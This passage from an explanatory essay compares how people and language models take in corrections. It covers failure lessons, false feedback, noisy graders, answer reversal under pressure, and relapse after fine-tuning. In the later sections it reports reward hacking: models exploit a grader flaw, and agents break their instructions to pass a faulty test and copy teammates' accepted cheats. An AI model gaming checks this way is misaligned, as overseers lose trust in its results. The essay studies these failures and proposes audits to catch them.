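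A current model may also overreact to a failure. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a choice between two tools, each with a long reliability record. The better tool had just failed by chance. A model chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time when it also read a lesson it had written about this failure in an earlier session, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. It had information about the failure in both cases.

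Almost all of the harm therefore came from the lesson rather than the bare record of the failure. Part of the cause may be the instruction for writing lessons after a failure, which was to give ways to recover and so encouraged recommending a change. When the same neutral instruction was used for successes and failures, and the model was also allowed to say that nothing needed to change, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent. The effect was clear in six of the models and small or absent in the Claude and GPT models.

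These results suggest that large reasoning models are much less prone to blind copying than Gumaan's small ones. Repeating Gumaan's measurement on a current large model would test this more directly.

### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

A small model that repeats a failed call is somewhat like the amnesic patients in Baddeley and Wilson's experiment, who tended to repeat errors because they couldn't remember the corrections. In both cases, a trace of the error affects the next response more than the fact that the error was wrong.

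But the patient has lost the correction, while the model has it in its context, right after the failed call. A written reminder might therefore help the patient, whereas a fuller error message did not help Gumaan's models. According to the recursive reminding account, healthy people may even benefit from remembering an error together with its correction. The small models had both in their context and still became more likely to repeat the error.

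The remedies also differ. A therapist has to prevent the error because nobody can remove its trace from the patient's memory, whereas software can delete a failed call from the model's context at any time, and the call leaves no trace in the weights. The comparison therefore supports editing a small model's mistakes out of its context, but not preventing the model from making them.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

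A model might also return to a failed option because it gives bad outcomes too little weight. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Claude v1.3, an early chatbot model. The model chose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, with all its earlier results in its context. The researchers fitted a version of the delta rule to its choices, with one learning rate for outcomes better than expected and another for outcomes worse than expected.

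The rates were 0.87 for wins and 0.10 for losses. Suppose the model's expected payout from a machine is 25 cents. A win raises it by 0.87 × 25, to about 47 cents, while a loss lowers it by 0.10 × 25, to 22.5 cents. After one win, six losses in a row would bring it back below 25 cents.

The model learned more from good results than from bad ones when they came from the machine it had chosen. When the context also showed what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. In both cases, it learned most from evidence that its choice had been right. The asymmetry disappeared when the text said that somebody else had played.

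Schubert and colleagues took their tasks from research on people. Germain Lefebvre and colleagues had reported a similar but weaker asymmetry in people in 2017. In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues found that the asymmetry reversed for options people had not chosen and disappeared when people could not make the choice themselves.

The human bias may be partly an artefact of the analysis. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that an unbiased learner can look biased if its learning rate falls over time but researchers fit a model with constant rates. After the first few choices, new outcomes have little effect on such a learner's preferences, and a model with constant rates can reproduce this by giving later losses little weight.

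The same objection applies to the language model, because Schubert and colleagues also fitted constant learning rates. They found the same three patterns in small networks they trained to do these tasks as well as possible, and concluded that the asymmetry may be a sensible strategy, at least in these tasks. But networks trained this way tend to learn much as an ideal statistical learner would, so their asymmetry could be the artefact that *Bias or Optimality?* describes.

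Later tests with other models do not show one consistent bias:

- Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that four models, like the people in Palminteri's earlier work, partly judged an option by how it compared with the alternative beside it. When the context spelled out these comparisons, the models chose better between familiar pairs but worse between new ones.
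- In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), most models stayed with an option after a win and switched after a loss, which is far from ignoring losses. The weaker models kept to their old choice after the odds had reversed.
- *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found signs that models rely on the most recent outcome.
- *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models two options that paid equally often. People divided their choices evenly, but the models almost always started with the first option, and early wins kept them there.

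Nakayashiki's result is in the opposite direction from Schubert's. A lesson from an unlucky failure led models to choose the worse tool, while a lesson from a lucky success had almost no such effect. How a model weighs its failures evidently depends on the model, the task and how the failure is presented, so developers can't assume that an agent has the human bias.

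## Checking that a correction was right and that it lasts

A correction can fail even after the learner takes it in, either because it was wrong or because the old answer comes back later.

### False feedback after a right answer

Nearly all experiments on hypercorrection gave people true feedback. In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich sometimes gave false feedback. In their first experiment, 29 students answered 64 general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each answer, a word appeared in red for two seconds. Students who had made an error saw the right answer, while those who had answered correctly saw a plausible wrong one, but nobody told them which red words were correct. They later had to recall the red words, and then give the answers they believed were true.

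After errors, confidence had an average gamma correlation of 0.29 with recall of the red word, which is the usual hypercorrection effect. After right answers, the correlation was 0.11, which did not differ significantly from zero or from the correlation after errors, so this experiment alone can't show that people treat true and false corrections differently. In the second experiment, students learned straight away whether each red word was true. The correlation was 0.27 after errors and 0.02 after right answers, a significant difference. People did not hypercorrect in any of the five experiments when false feedback followed a right answer. In the fourth, which had the most participants, the correlation was −0.17, so people were less likely to recall the false word the more confident they had been in their right answer.

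False feedback still did damage. When the students in the first experiment had to give the true answers, they repeated only 60 per cent of the answers they had originally got right. In the second experiment, where the students knew which words were false, they repeated 85 per cent.

Metcalfe and Eich suggest that people quickly check feedback against what else they know. In their example, people are asked for the largest American state east of the Mississippi and then told "Texas". Someone who answered "Georgia" can reject this because Texas lies west of the river, but someone who answered "Minnesota" is probably unsure where the river runs and may accept it. This would explain why people learned false feedback better after confident errors.

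### A weight update can't reject a false correction

Supervised fine-tuning does not check whether a correction is right. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.05, and the training text says "Sydney". Two updates with a step size of 1 make Sydney more likely than Canberra, as in the earlier example of a confident error, so the model's confidence in the right answer does not prevent the change.

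Reinforcement learning happens to give some protection against wrong answer keys. If the key lists Sydney as Australia's capital but the model always answers Canberra, every answer scores 0, so every advantage is zero and the weights stay the same. The wrong key does harm only if the model sometimes answers Sydney.

A grader, meaning whatever scores the answers, can also make mistakes when the key is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes. Suppose a grader rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. Right answers then earn 1 − r on average and wrong ones earn w, so the difference is

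gap = 1 − r − w

If a checker's mistakes are random, they shrink the learning signal but don't change its direction, as long as the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the gap between its two acceptance rates was 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its gap was 0.50.

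Some models tolerate a great deal of random error. In one experiment in the survey, a Qwen model trained with the scores reversed on 40 per cent of questions reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained with correct scores. The gap there was only 0.20. But a Llama model collapsed with 30 per cent reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the best programming score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5 to 30 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run.

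Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes do more harm. They reward the model for the errors it already makes most often. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys made from its own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had reported little damage from such keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With those removed, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 per cent lower than with correct keys, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for using the required format. With several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

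The harm from wrong answer keys still depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the keys with the wrong answers each model gave most often. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the keys wrong, while a Llama model got worse at 50 per cent.

A rising score is weak evidence that the feedback was right. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to the model having memorised test problems, and found consistent improvement only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that incorrect rewards helped Qwen3-8B but not a Llama or an OLMo model. Gupta and Joshi regard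 the cause as unsettled, since other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the model's strength.

### Talking a model out of a right answer

When a false correction appears in a model's input instead of its training data, the model can compare it with what it has already learned, but it doesn't always do so well. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise got wrong about 1 per cent of the time. A short note naming a wrong option, placed just before the model answered, raised the error rate to 21.7 per cent. A note with a persuasive false argument, placed before the question, raised it to 67.2 per cent.

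Ni also tried to protect right answers on questions that the model got right only some of the time. The model gave up 27.6 per cent of its right answers after a bare false note, but 1.9 per cent when Ni put its first answer and reasoning back into the context before the note. The same text also protected wrong answers. A bare note with the right answer corrected 80.2 per cent of errors without the earlier reasoning and 23.3 per cent with it. The reasoning protected right answers about equally well when Ni presented it as somebody else's.

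This differs from the human experiments, in which being right seemed to help people resist a false correction. Ni's model kept to whatever reasoning was in its context. Arguments were more likely to change its answers, and a true explanation corrected 71.4 per cent of its errors even when its earlier reasoning was in the context. These results come from one model, and others may be much harder to mislead. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of this model's right answers but under 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

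The room a model has to reason also matters. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. Qwen3-4B's results on a broad set of exam questions were as follows:

| Longest reply allowed | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
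| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 (not significant) |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |

With more room, the model gave up slightly more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. If a model is right on a share a of questions at first, gives up a share k of those answers and corrects a share c of its errors, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For the longer replies, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. At the same rates, a model that was right 85 per cent of the time would lose about 5 points, because it would have more right answers to spoil. But the rates also depend on the questions. On an easier set, where Qwen3-4B was right 86 per cent of the time, it changed only 3.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones and gained 3.9 points.

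A model that rarely changes its answers would score well on a test that counts only the right answers it abandons. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from giving in to pressure, and gave it no room to reason, the model also stopped correcting nearly all its errors.

### When a model can fool the grader

A model can learn to exploit a grading mistake that it can trigger, but not one that occurs at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied graders with exploitable flaws built in. One accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with this grader ended up with 0.6 per cent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound grader. When the trick worked 80 per cent of the time, it delayed learning but no longer caused a complete collapse. When it worked half the time, the model didn't exploit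 it. A grader's error rate is therefore less informative than whether the model can find a way to trigger the errors repeatedly.

Models can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

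When working alone, 7 per cent of agents using one model cheated. In teams using that model, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw the rejected work cheated. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because in another experiment 33 per cent cheated before seeing any teammate's work, after reading that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. A clearer comparison kept the cheat the same and changed only its recorded outcome. When the cheat was recorded as having passed, 96 per cent of agents copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the decision lowered this to 68 per cent.

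Gumaan's small models also tended to repeat a failed call that was still in their context, regardless of the error message. But Vaid's agents wrote their own code and often gave the acceptance of the cheat as their reason, so they were not simply copying text. Seeing a cheat may show an agent how to cheat and make cheating seem allowed, and a later rejection changes only whether it seems allowed.

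The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For GPT-4.1, a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The rate fell from 70 to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only written notes.

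### Old responses that come back

A right correction may suppress an error without erasing it. Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal by giving them food after it. When he repeated the signal without food, they gradually stopped salivating, which psychologists call extinction. After a rest, the signal made them salivate again, though less than before, an effect known as spontaneous recovery.

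Later researchers found that an extinguished response can also return when the animal moves to a different place or receives the food again without the signal. These findings suggest that the animal keeps the old association and also learns something new, roughly that the signal no longer means food here. Estes's rats went back to pressing the bar when the shocks stopped, and the confident errors in the study by Butler and colleagues tended to return within a week.

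Time alone doesn't bring back a language model's old behaviour, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. Even a learner that keeps updating doesn't necessarily show spontaneous recovery. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) proves that a simplified model using the delta rule can extinguish a response, and that the response doesn't return while the model handles unrelated signals. The other two ways a response can return are closer parallels, since a differently worded prompt or further training can bring back a model's old behaviour.

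Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long suppressed knowledge lasts. They trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model had almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth update, but its internal representation of French was largely intact. When they put French back into the training data at that stage, the model recovered it immediately. When they did so after much longer fine-tuning on English, it relearned French far more slowly.

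They attribute suppression to a steady push and erasure to random drift. With the training method they used, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. After t updates in the same direction, the weight has moved t times the learning rate, but after t updates in random directions, it has typically moved only √t times the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to erasure. Their experiments with an artificial grammar matched this prediction. In larger models trained to write code, they found the same separation only in some cases.

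Misbehaviour that training has removed can also return. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to choose a wrong option whenever the prompt hinted at it, then used supervised fine-tuning to remove the habit. The fine-tuning reduced the share of questions on which a hint misled the model from 70.3 to 5.9 per cent, counting only questions it got right without a hint. After further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the share rose to 11.1 per cent, still below the 26.1 per cent measured before any of this training. In a smaller Qwen model, the share hardly rose. A broader kind of misbehaviour, which the researchers had produced by training on insecure code, did not return after unrelated training.

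In most tests, the most durable method was a form of reinforcement learning that started the model partway through a bad answer and rewarded it for recovering. With this method, hints misled the model in 2.0 per cent of cases before the unrelated training and 4.1 per cent after it. The method may work because the model practises abandoning a mistake it has already begun to make, as well as not starting one.

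Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, gives similarly mixed results:

- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back content that a model had supposedly unlearned.
- *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small amount of loosely related text was enough.
- In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret returned within three training steps on the secret itself, but not after 50 steps on background text that never mentioned it.

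### Four checks

These results suggest four checks after any correction:

1. Retest after a delay. For people, the delay should be days or weeks instead of minutes. For a model, the retest should follow the next round of training, because waiting changes nothing. A trainer can also retrain a copy on the old behaviour and see how quickly it returns. Fast relearning is evidence of suppressed knowledge only if a model that never had that knowledge learns more slowly.

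2. Reword the questions. A learner may have corrected one phrasing and kept the error elsewhere. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) tested unlearned narratives with several kinds of prompt and found that removal was uneven. When the prompts masked the names in one of the narratives, real names even began to appear in the answers after unlearning, though in only 43 of 27,720 cases.

3. Retest questions that the learner used to get right. Likelihood displacement can lower the probability of right answers, and a new rule can spread too far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained models to make one particular algebra mistake, and the models also made it on problems where it didn't apply. Making at least a quarter of the examples correct prevented this. The researchers were teaching an error on purpose, but a correction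 might spread in the same way.

4. Audit the grader. Somebody should check by hand a random sample of the answers it accepted and another of those it rejected, because the two error rates can differ greatly. The samples should come from the model's own answers, and should include any that look designed to please the grader.

The answer key also needs checking. When Ni had another model check the keys of 827 questions from a widely used benchmark, it flagged 11.2 per cent of them as possibly wrong. But small samples can mislead. Zhu and Kang first looked at 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 (40 per cent) were right, while their full check put the share at 16.4 per cent. A random sample of 100 with no mistakes would be fairly reassuring, because if the true error rate were 3 per cent, the chance of drawing one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

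Auditing a grader once before training isn't enough, because a grader that works on a weak model's answers may fail on a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring a grader's errors at both the start and the end of training.
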